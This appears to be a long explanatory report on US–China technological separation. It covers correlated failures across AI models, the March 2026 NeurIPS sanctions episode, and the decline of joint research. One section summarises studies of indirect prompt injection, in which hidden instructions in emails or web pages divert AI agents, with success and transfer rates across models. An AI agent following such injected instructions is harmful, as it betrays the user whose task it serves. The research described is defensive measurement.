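A second system of equal quality leaves the expected loss unchanged, at 10% of users, but makes a complete failure ten times rarer. The second system is worth having if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. It often is, because users whose systems still work can help the others. A hospital can send patients to a nearby hospital that uses different software, and a stranded passenger can rebook with another airline.

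Separate blocs probably cannot both build systems as secure as a shared one, since each has a smaller budget for finding flaws and receives fewer of the other's warnings. If each system's flaw rate rises to 15%, the expected loss also rises to 15%. Two systems are then better only if a complete failure is more than 3.3 times as bad as losing half.

The last row drops the assumption of independence. When two systems each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is

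p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means they always happen together. At 0.5, the chance that both systems fail is 8.6%, almost as high as the chance that one shared system would fail. Dividing the systems would be justified only if losing both were more than nine times as bad as losing one.

Connecting the systems can make matters even worse. If a company runs two remote-access products on the same network, an attacker needs a flaw in only one. If each product has an independent 10% chance of having such a flaw, the chance of a way in is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. At 15% each, it is nearly 28%. A second system helps in an outage if it can take over for the first, but it also gives an intruder another possible way in.

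The 1% chance of complete failure also applies only to the world as a whole. If each bloc uses a single system, each country still has a 10% chance of losing service completely. Its citizens benefit from the other bloc's working system only if they are allowed to switch to it.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that different companies' AI models often fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong answers 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance.

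Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that gap is justified, because good rankings should agree on which applicants are unsuitable.

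Voting among models therefore helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user could not tell which one.

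Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to about two. This comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions.

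Some shared errors are nearly unavoidable, because trick questions mislead most readers and surprising events catch out most forecasters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how much more often two models gave the same wrong answer than other models' tendency to give it would predict. They also measured how different 38 models were by compressing pairs of their answers together. If one model's text makes another's easier to compress, the two write in similar patterns.

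Excess agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, fell 48%, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences between models therefore seem to help, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. How much the models' answers differed in meaning made almost no difference. The study was observational, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this measure makes a system more reliable.

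### Whether one attack works on many models

Security depends on whether an attack on one model also works on another. AI agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text to divert the agent from its user's task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 American and Chinese models. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most robust model and 8.5% of the time against the least robust.

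The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. There were only 44 such attacks, so these rates are rough. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Differences between models thus protected stronger models from attacks designed for weaker ones, but did little to protect the weaker models.

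Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar pattern with 630 combinations of task and attack. The attacks succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-5 and 43% of the time against DeepSeek-R1. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, about twice the 43% expected if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated.

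*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment (2025)* found that models from one developer also tend to share weaknesses. But a bloc that builds its own, weaker model gets one that fails more often and is still exposed to many of the attacks that beat the stronger one. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may resist the attacks better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16% of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues retried, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

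### How separate the American and Chinese systems are

The two countries' AI systems differ most in hardware. A design error in one of Nvidia's chips should not affect Huawei's, and a second source of chips also protects buyers if a factory stops production. The two countries also use mostly separate security software, which is why the CrowdStrike outage largely spared China.

They share much more of the software between the chips and the models. PyTorch, a free toolkit that began at Meta, is the usual way to build a model in both countries, and Huawei maintains an adapter that lets it run on Ascend chips. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker use a malicious model file to take over the computer that loaded it, even with the recommended safety setting on. Such a flaw can expose developers in both countries, whatever chips they use.

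Models share some training data too. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepSeek's mathematical model, DeepSeekMath, were both trained partly on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Rivals also learn from each other through distillation and published methods. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Its training data probably included ChatGPT's answers, which could have been copied deliberately or picked up from the open web.

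*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) directly compares American and Chinese models. The researchers gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of Qwen, another Chinese model (0.82). The researchers suggest shared data as a possible cause but did not test this.

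Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, though some remained after they allowed for this. The objection weakens the cross-border comparison less, since both pairs of models answered the same requests. A bigger problem is that Tieman and Markou found that similar meaning poorly predicts shared mistakes.

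None of these studies measured the correlation between an entire American stack and an entire Chinese one. The correlation is probably low for chips and security products, and higher for models and open-source tools. Blocs therefore pay the most for variety in hardware, while some of the flaws most likely to affect both sides are in the software they still share.

### When variety protects, and whether it needs a border

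Variety protects best against failures that spread through identical copies, such as a bad update or a worm. It works when the alternatives are about equally good, have few parts in common, and are available to users whose own system has failed. It does little against a weakness that all the alternatives share, and it can help an intruder who needs only one way in.

Companies tend to buy too little variety. An airline chooses the security product that looks best for the airline, and has no reason to care that its competitors have chosen the same one. Political division can force variety on a market that would not otherwise provide it, which is the best argument for counting China's escape from the outage as a benefit of separation.

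Governments have cheaper ways to get the same protection. They can require hospitals or airlines to spread their business over several suppliers, or to keep a simple fallback that uses different software. *CrowdStrike crash*, a commentary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, recommends central tools for everyday security, because a single tool is easier to manage, and separate backups for emergencies. If four independent suppliers each had a quarter of the users and the same 10% flaw rate, all four would fail in the same year only 0.01% of the time. Customers of a failed supplier could also move to another.

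Some variety is possible with a single supplier. CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them, so its users do not all run the same version at once. If the first stage had reached only 1% of the affected computers in July 2024, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided that staff noticed the problem and stopped the release. However, customers who receive the rules last wait longer for protection against new attacks.

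Using several suppliers from one country does not protect buyers when the danger comes from that country's government, as in the June 2026 cut-off. Buyers then also need suppliers from other countries, which an open market can provide as long as governments let their citizens buy from both sides.

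## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

American and Chinese researchers work with increasingly separate chips and security software, but they still present their findings at the same conferences. In March 2026 a rule at one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), appeared to ban papers from Huawei and other Chinese organisations under US sanctions. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and NeurIPS withdrew the rule after four days and apologised. Some of the Chinese countermeasures remained in place after the apology.

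### Why a paper there matters

A non-profit foundation in California runs NeurIPS, an annual AI conference that dates from 1987. Most scientists publish their best work in journals, but AI researchers prefer a few annual conferences like this one, where other specialists review each paper anonymously. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a paper for the 2017 meeting. The 2025 meeting received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, about a quarter (NeurIPS, 2025).

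An accepted paper helps a doctoral student find a job and a professor win grants. Researchers at Carnegie China use NeurIPS papers to decide who belongs to the world's AI elite, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. In China the rewards are more formal, because many universities consult a ranked list of conferences when they award degrees, jobs and promotions. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main society for the country's computer scientists, publishes the list and places NeurIPS in the top rank, A. If the CCF removed NeurIPS, the same paper would do less for its Chinese author's career.

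The conference also depends on Chinese researchers. The Wire China cites an analysis that found China overtook the US in papers presented at the 2025 meeting. Chinese researchers also serve as reviewers, and NeurIPS had 21,921 reviewers that year. If each paper gets four reviews, each reviewer handles about four papers. If a tenth of reviewers refused to serve, the rest would have 11% more work.

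### Five days in March

NeurIPS released its handbook for the 2026 meeting on 23 March. One clause barred submissions from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), the people and organisations that the US Treasury has cut off from almost all dealings with Americans. It also barred submissions from anyone representing or affiliated with an SDN. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains. Anyone who searched for Huawei would have found an entry and could reasonably have concluded that its papers were banned.

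The affiliation clause made the apparent ban much wider, because most AI papers have several authors. Suppose 3% of researchers work for a listed organisation and each paper has six authors chosen at random. The chance that at least one author works for a listed organisation is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. The real share would be lower, since colleagues tend to write together, but many university researchers had a co-author whose affiliation might bar their paper.

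On Wednesday 25 March the CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange. It urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference, and threatened to take NeurIPS off its list unless the rule was corrected. On Thursday the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected too, as did some researchers the ban did not affect. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, was neither at a listed institution nor a citizen of a sanctioned country, but announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year.

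The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the largest federation of scientific societies in China, took the most concrete steps on 27 March. CAST's *Statement* (2026) ended travel funding for the 2026 meeting and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also barred applicants for CAST projects from listing papers from the meeting among their "representative achievements", the selected works that support an application. However, CAST would still recognise the influence of these papers if China's national scientific societies evaluated them fairly.

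NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team and denied intending to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link with one to the SDN list. The timing suggests the boycott hastened the correction, but NeurIPS would have had good reason to fix the link anyway once researchers pointed out the error.

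### What US law forbids

The US keeps several blacklists, and being on one of them doesn't have the same consequences as being on another. Three matter here.

| List | Department | What it restricts | Chinese examples | Effect on a NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services | Integrity Technology Group, a cybersecurity firm | NeurIPS refuses it |
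| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Buying and selling the companies' shares | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime | None |
| Entity List | Commerce | Supplying controlled goods, software or technology | Huawei, SMIC, several universities | Normally none, because the rules exempt research meant for publication |

OFAC's search tool covers the first two lists and labels each result with its programme. Huawei's entry comes from a programme that restricts investors, not conference organisers. News reports added to the confusion. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, reported that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Entity List, which would have included universities. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) placed Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list. If they had been on it, the correction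 on 27 March would have changed nothing for them.

The corrected rule still excludes some Chinese researchers. Reuters describes the SDN list as a tool often used against militants and drug traffickers, but the list also includes Chinese companies that the Treasury accuses of hacking or of helping Iran and Russia. Global Times reports, without citing a source, that 873 Chinese entities are under US sanctions, a figure that may cover more than one list.

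Sanctions on SDNs cover services as well as money and goods. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* classes peer review, editing and publishing as services. This has some logic, since reviewers give free expert advice and publication improves the authors' reputations. But since 1988 US law has exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from many sanctions. Whether peer review is exempt depends on whether it passes on an existing work or helps create a new one.

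OFAC faced this question two decades ago in a case involving the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large American publisher of engineering research. It first ruled that journals needed a licence to edit papers by authors in countries under US embargo, such as Iran and Cuba. In 2004 it reversed the ruling and allowed IEEE to continue peer review and copyediting. According to Caixin's summary, substantially rewriting a paper or co-writing it with a sanctioned party could still count as a prohibited service.

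NeurIPS reviewers ask for changes but do not rewrite papers, so their work looks like the kind that OFAC allowed. OFAC's ruling was about whole countries, not individually listed parties, so it does not settle what NeurIPS may do for an SDN. Even the corrected rule may be stricter than the law. Its affiliation clause probably is, because the Treasury automatically extends a block only to organisations at least half owned by SDNs, while "affiliated" could include a visiting professor.

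Lawyers have good reasons to be this cautious. The Treasury can fine an organisation for breaking the rules by accident, and the maximum is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The foundation would pay that fine, while a wrongly rejected paper harms its authors. Applying one broad rule is also cheaper than having a lawyer check the affiliations of tens of thousands of authors.

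Some societies have stricter written policies. The Association for Iron & Steel Technology's *Commerce Prohibition Policy for OFAC Sanctioned Countries* (2026) rules out business with anyone ordinarily resident in Cuba, Iran or North Korea. OFAC can grant licences for otherwise prohibited services, and Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should state whether it had asked for an exemption.

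### The Huawei reviewers of 2019

IEEE made a similar mistake with Chinese researchers in May 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that month, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could still submit papers but could not serve as reviewers or editors. It feared that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei engineer would count as an export if the manuscript contained controlled technology.

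A professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the CCF suspended cooperation with IEEE's communications society. In early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules, IEEE let the Huawei reviewers return. The regulations already exempted manuscripts that authors send to editors and reviewers for publication, so the law had not required IEEE's restriction.

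Both cases began with an American organiser reading US law too broadly, and both organisers retreated within days. IEEE at least had a new listing to interpret. NeurIPS had previously applied its ban only to SDNs, so it could have kept its old wording. The Chinese response was stronger in 2026, when several societies acted together and CAST used money and academic credit as well as protest.

### What lasted after the apology

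CAST's penalties remained in place after the apology. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still would not count papers from the 2026 meeting in its assessments. CAST does not appear to have publicly announced since then that it would restore the funding or the recognition. The penalties apply only to CAST's own programmes, and most Chinese grants for basic research come from another body, the National Natural Science Foundation.

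The loss of travel money matters because NeurIPS (2026) requires an author of each accepted paper to register for the meeting and somebody to present it in person. The conference may withdraw the paper's accepted status if nobody does. The three sites are Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, all long flights from China. NeurIPS offers some financial aid to students, but a student without that aid or a well-funded supervisor could lose the publication even after the paper is accepted.

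Some people also declined to help run the conference. Caixin's summary names two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles and a University of Illinois professor who declined to review for the first time since 2020. Others in China turned down invitations to oversee reviewing. Tan welcomed the correction but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared submitting would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors came from different regions and companies with different constraints. These accounts come from a few anonymous people who spoke before the submission deadline in early May.

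There appear to be no public figures yet for Chinese submissions or acceptances at the 2026 meeting, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. The partial evidence is mixed:

- NeurIPS (2026) reports 477 proposals for workshops, significantly more than in 2025, but doesn't break them down by country.
- The published organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.
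- An undated list at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* still gives NeurIPS 2026 an A. This suggests that the CCF did not carry out its threat, although the page may simply be out of date.

The total number of submissions would not show the boycott's effect either. Submissions grew from about 9,500 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or 18% a year, and at that pace 2026 would bring about 3,900 more. If 10,000 papers would normally come from China and a tenth of them were withheld, that growth would hide the loss of 1,000 papers. A better test would compare China's share of accepted papers at NeurIPS with its share at similar conferences that nobody boycotted.

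### A mended error or a step towards separation

The evidence for an innocent error is strong. The clause that Global Times quotes from the original handbook covers only SDNs and their affiliates, so the wider ban came from the link. There is no public sign that any US official asked for the wider ban. Even the corrected eligibility page places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury, which suggests carelessness more than policy.

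CAST kept its penalties after NeurIPS had fixed the error, so the error does not explain why they remained. In the two weeks after the apology, CAST and other national bodies approached organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of them. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that Chinese scientists could not always tie their future to rules that others made.

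Caution is also common among American researchers, whether or not a rule requires it. A computer scientist at a leading public university told The Wire China that he is very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues because he fears scrutiny, even though his research is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said.

But the Chinese societies were protesting against exclusion. The CCF demanded that all institutions regain equal rights to submit, and its threat would lapse if NeurIPS complied. CAST has announced penalties only for the 2026 meeting. If CAST extends them to 2027, they will be much harder to explain as a response to a four-day mistake.

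The law itself caused little of the harm, since it excludes about as many people after the episode as before. Over-compliance caused the alarm, and retaliation caused most of the losses that continued. Both harmed Chinese researchers, especially students and junior staff, who have the least money and the greatest need for a recognised paper.

The wider ban would have brought the US government almost no benefit. Conference papers pass knowledge from authors to readers, so refusing Huawei's papers would mainly have kept the company's findings from Americans. Huawei would have lost the reviewers' comments and some prestige.

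Stronger domestic conferences would help protect China against another exclusion. They would need their own reviewers, and they could replace what NeurIPS offers only if foreign researchers attended. Most papers would still circulate as free preprints, so the main losses would be criticism from abroad, chance meetings and recruitment.

Some researchers want the NeurIPS Foundation to leave US jurisdiction instead. Holding the meeting in Sydney or Paris makes no difference, because US sanctions law applies to the organiser wherever it meets. A foundation registered in another country could write its own rules, but US sanctions would still apply to American reviewers personally.

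## What the loss of joint research costs

American and Chinese scientists had been writing fewer papers together for years before the NeurIPS dispute. Joint papers are easy to count because databases record most papers' authors and where they work. Estimating the value of the joint papers that were never written is much harder, and only a handful of studies try.

### How far joint work has fallen

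Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped the links between countries in 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. Western countries led a single network until 2009, and China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, when relations between the US and Chinese governments were already worsening. Zhang and colleagues call the phase since 2022 "strategic bifurcation" and argue that political intervention and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom. China now publishes the most papers, but the US remains more influential in the network.

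A map of co-authors cannot show why a partnership ended. Papers also take years to produce, so the counts for 2022 partly reflect projects that began before the pandemic.

Across all the sciences, the number of joint US–China papers fell by 18%, from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) takes these figures from the US National Science Foundation and reports a similar fall of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024 in a second database. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, is a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. Joint US–EU papers rose by 21% between 2017 and 2024, and joint US–India papers nearly doubled, so American scientists had not turned away from foreign partners in general.

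Simon and Wagner also report that joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54% over a decade, while those on genetic associations rose by 78%. They link the pattern to security concerns and Chinese industrial policy, but neither explanation fits well with the 46% fall in joint papers on water treatment. Part of the drop in joint papers on neural networks may also be due to the topic label going out of fashion.

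ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* allows for the growth of science as a whole. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, analysed more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies that it considers critical. It gives each joint paper a weight, which shrinks as authors from other countries join. A paper by one American and one Chinese scientist therefore counts for more than the same paper with three German co-authors. If C(A,B) is the sum of these weights for countries A and B in one year, and R(A) and R(B) are the two countries' total research output, the intensity of their collaboration is

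I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R(A) × R(B))

The square root gives a geometric average, which keeps the larger producer from dominating the result. US–China collaboration peaked in 2019, and its intensity has since declined towards its 2005 level. The share of China's international collaborations that involve Americans has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now, though the US remains China's largest partner.

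ASPI credits the security policies that Western governments adopted from the late 2010s. The timing fits, because the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in November 2018. But the formula cannot separate the programme's effect from that of other changes in the same years, and it is sensitive to China's rapid growth.

### Why the AI figures seem to disagree

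Studies of AI alone appear to contradict one another. Using nearly 500,000 AI papers published up to 2021, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that American papers have become more likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers have become slightly less likely to have an American one since 2017. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to a fall in China–US collaboration. Yet *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China was still the strongest AI research partner of the US, the UK and the EU in data up to 2024.

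China's growth causes much of the confusion. Its share of the world's AI publications rose from less than 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Suppose the US and China each publish 100,000 papers, 10,000 of them jointly. Later the US publishes 110,000 and China 200,000, including 12,000 joint papers. The table shows this change by the usual measures.

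| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 10% | 10.9% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 6% |
| Intensity, counting each joint paper as 1 | 10% | 8.1% |

Collaboration has risen by two of these measures and fallen by the other two, although nobody in the example has ended a partnership.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, remove the effect of size in another way. They take about 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and calculate how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if partners matched at random, given how much each country collaborates overall. Then they calculate

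z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

If chance alone would produce 1,000 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 50, and the actual number is 850, the z-score is −3. The US and China have collaborated and cited each other less than expected since the 2000s, and the gap has widened even as the number of joint papers and citations grew.

That result weakens the argument that American policy in 2018 started the separation, since the gap is a decade older. Distance, language and closer partners elsewhere may have contributed. The z-score measures how unlikely a gap is to be chance more than how large it is.

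Gallo and colleagues also found that Britain and Germany have moved closer to the US and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have done the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both. These six countries could carry ideas between the two sides, much as connector economies carry trade.

### Where AI researchers work

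Researchers know much that never appears in their papers, so their movements are another measure of separation. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 authors with papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about 40% of the total. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the US, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

Over the same three years, the share of researchers working in the US who trained in China rose by 4 percentage points. The table shows how both changes can happen, using counts from Hindustan Times and the exact shares from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

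| Authors in the sample | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,153 | 10,280 | 3.3 times |
| With a first degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 | 4.0 times |
| With a first degree from China, working elsewhere | about 630 | about 1,830 | 2.9 times |
| Working in China | about 850 | about 4,170 | 4.9 times |
| Working in the US | about 1,460 | about 3,520 | 2.4 times |

China kept 69% of its graduates in 2025, up from 57%, but the number who left still nearly tripled because it had trained four times as many. The US workforce in the sample grew more slowly than the number who left, and Chinese graduates who chose American employers became a larger part of it. The growth column reflects a bigger sample as well as a bigger conference, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

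Ma and Yang could trace only authors who keep structured profiles of their education and jobs. They classify people by where they earned their undergraduate degree, which may not match their nationality. A company that stops publishing its research also drops out of the data. The data may therefore miss more people in the US than in China, since the leading American developers keep their best models closed.

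Few established researchers have gone back to China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up an earlier sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of the 100 Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). That is a loss of about 2% a year, and some of the other 13 may have moved to a third country or stopped doing research.

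China's gain therefore comes mostly from younger people who never leave. In an interview reported by the Greek technology site Infocom, Ma said that Chinese AI companies now pay salaries close to Silicon Valley's. The US limits visas for some Chinese graduate students, and Beijing can impose exit bans of months or years on citizens who break its export controls.

### Comparing scientists with and without Chinese ties

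A scientist who loses a Chinese co-author might find an equally good one in Canada. To test whether the loss matters, economists compare scientists exposed to the tensions with similar scientists who were not, before and after the tensions began. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the unexposed group to estimate how the exposed group would have changed without the tensions.

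In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied 35,140 life scientists in the US who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014. It compared them with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries.

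Jia and colleagues measured how often other papers cite each scientist's work. Average annual citations in the comparison group fell from 114 in 2015–2018 to 47.9 in 2019–2021, or 42% of the earlier figure, because newer papers had less time to be cited. In the group with Chinese ties, they fell from 383.8 to 147.4, or 38%. This was about 9% lower than if the group had followed the comparison group's trend. After adjusting for each scientist's background and earlier record, Jia and colleagues found a gap of about 10%. The number of papers fell by only about 1%.

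Scientists with Chinese ties were the more productive group and received about 60% of the sample's citations before 2019, so a 10% loss for them is roughly 6% of the total. That figure overstates the damage if readers cited other good papers instead. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

They also interviewed 12 scientists, who described what they had lost. Some had relied on equipment and laboratories in China, and many had recruited students through their Chinese partners. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others thought any mistake in their paperwork might bring an investigation, and they no longer started new projects with Chinese institutions.

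This reaction is called a chilling effect, in which people avoid something legal because they fear the consequences. By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, equal to less than 1% of the group with Chinese ties. Citations fell about as much at universities with no publicly known investigation as at those with one.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares funding across science and engineering for two matched groups of scientists in the US. The first group, 6,926 scientists, had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The second, 13,685 similar scientists, had other foreign partners. After 2019 the first group received 17.5% less federal money a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, against 5% of the second.

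Many scientists changed topic. Those who did lost no more federal funding than the comparison group, but this protection did not extend to scientists of Asian descent, early-career researchers or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. Scientists who move to a new field also tend to get fewer citations. Those who change topic may differ from those who stay in ways the data don't capture.

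Agencies may have rejected more applications, or scientists may have submitted fewer. The survey in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) suggests that fewer submissions are at least part of the explanation. Most of the scientists of Chinese origin surveyed felt the chilling effect of possible investigations, and some were considering avoiding federal grants or leaving the US.

Fear also seems to have affected people who had not yet started their careers. For *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) collected the online CVs of 129,223 doctoral students. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American programme, a drop of 15% relative to the average for all students. For graduates of the best universities the drop was 5.7 points. Ethnically Chinese students became 2.2 points more likely to enrol in another English-speaking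 country, rather than staying in China. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the US published 8 to 11% less than comparable colleagues.

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility contributed more to the decline than formal rules did. The decline began in 2016, when anti-China rhetoric rose during the presidential campaign, two years before the China Initiative. It was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states, and it also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names, which causes some errors, and their data include only people who chose to post a CV.

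None of these studies reports results for AI alone. The losses may be smaller in AI, because researchers share code freely and seldom need a partner's laboratory, or larger, because AI attracts more suspicion than medicine. Li and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese ties who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

### Whether public papers make up for it

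Researchers in both countries can still read each other's public papers, so fewer joint papers need not mean less shared knowledge. Citations are a test of this, because they show whose work researchers use.

Flynn and colleagues examined 2.1 million papers that teams in China published between 2011 and 2019. For each paper they compared the share of references to American work with the share to British work, so that a general shift towards Chinese research would not distort the result. After 2016 the American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British one, about 6.5% of its usual level. For recent papers in the top 1% of their fields, the fall was 3.2 points. But growing interest in British research would produce the same result as declining interest in American research.

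They found no change in the other direction, with American teams still citing Chinese work about as often as British teams did. Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American research also published about as much as those who had relied on British research, at least up to 2019.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) did find a loss in China. The China Initiative lowered the average quality of both the publications and the co-authors of Chinese researchers who already had American ties. Flynn and colleagues found no such fall when they weighted papers by the standing of the journal. The results may differ because Flynn and colleagues studied people who had read American work, while Aghion and colleagues studied people with direct ties to American researchers, and experienced colleagues are harder to replace than papers.

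*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reports a similar finding for AI. Collaboration may not be the cause, since strong researchers attract foreign partners more easily and would probably write influential papers anyway.

Nobody has measured how much effort the United States and China waste on duplicated research. Marina Zhang, who led the 2026 mapping study, warned in Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* that the two countries might pursue the same questions separately. Measuring the waste would require finding experiments that two teams ran without knowing about each other, and teams seldom publish failed experiments.

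### The pandemic, China's growth and changes in paperwork

The tensions did not cause all of the decline in the share of joint papers. Scientific American reports that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from 26.6% in 2018 to about 19% in 2023. But China's total output nearly doubled to 759,000 papers, so the number with a foreign co-author rose from about 110,000 to around 147,000. Most of the fall in share therefore came from faster growth in purely Chinese research.

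Growth cannot explain the drop from 55,000 to 45,000 joint papers with the US in the same way, because the number itself fell. But it may have contributed indirectly. A Chinese scientist with well-funded colleagues at home has less need for an American partner, and might have collaborated less even if relations had stayed friendly.

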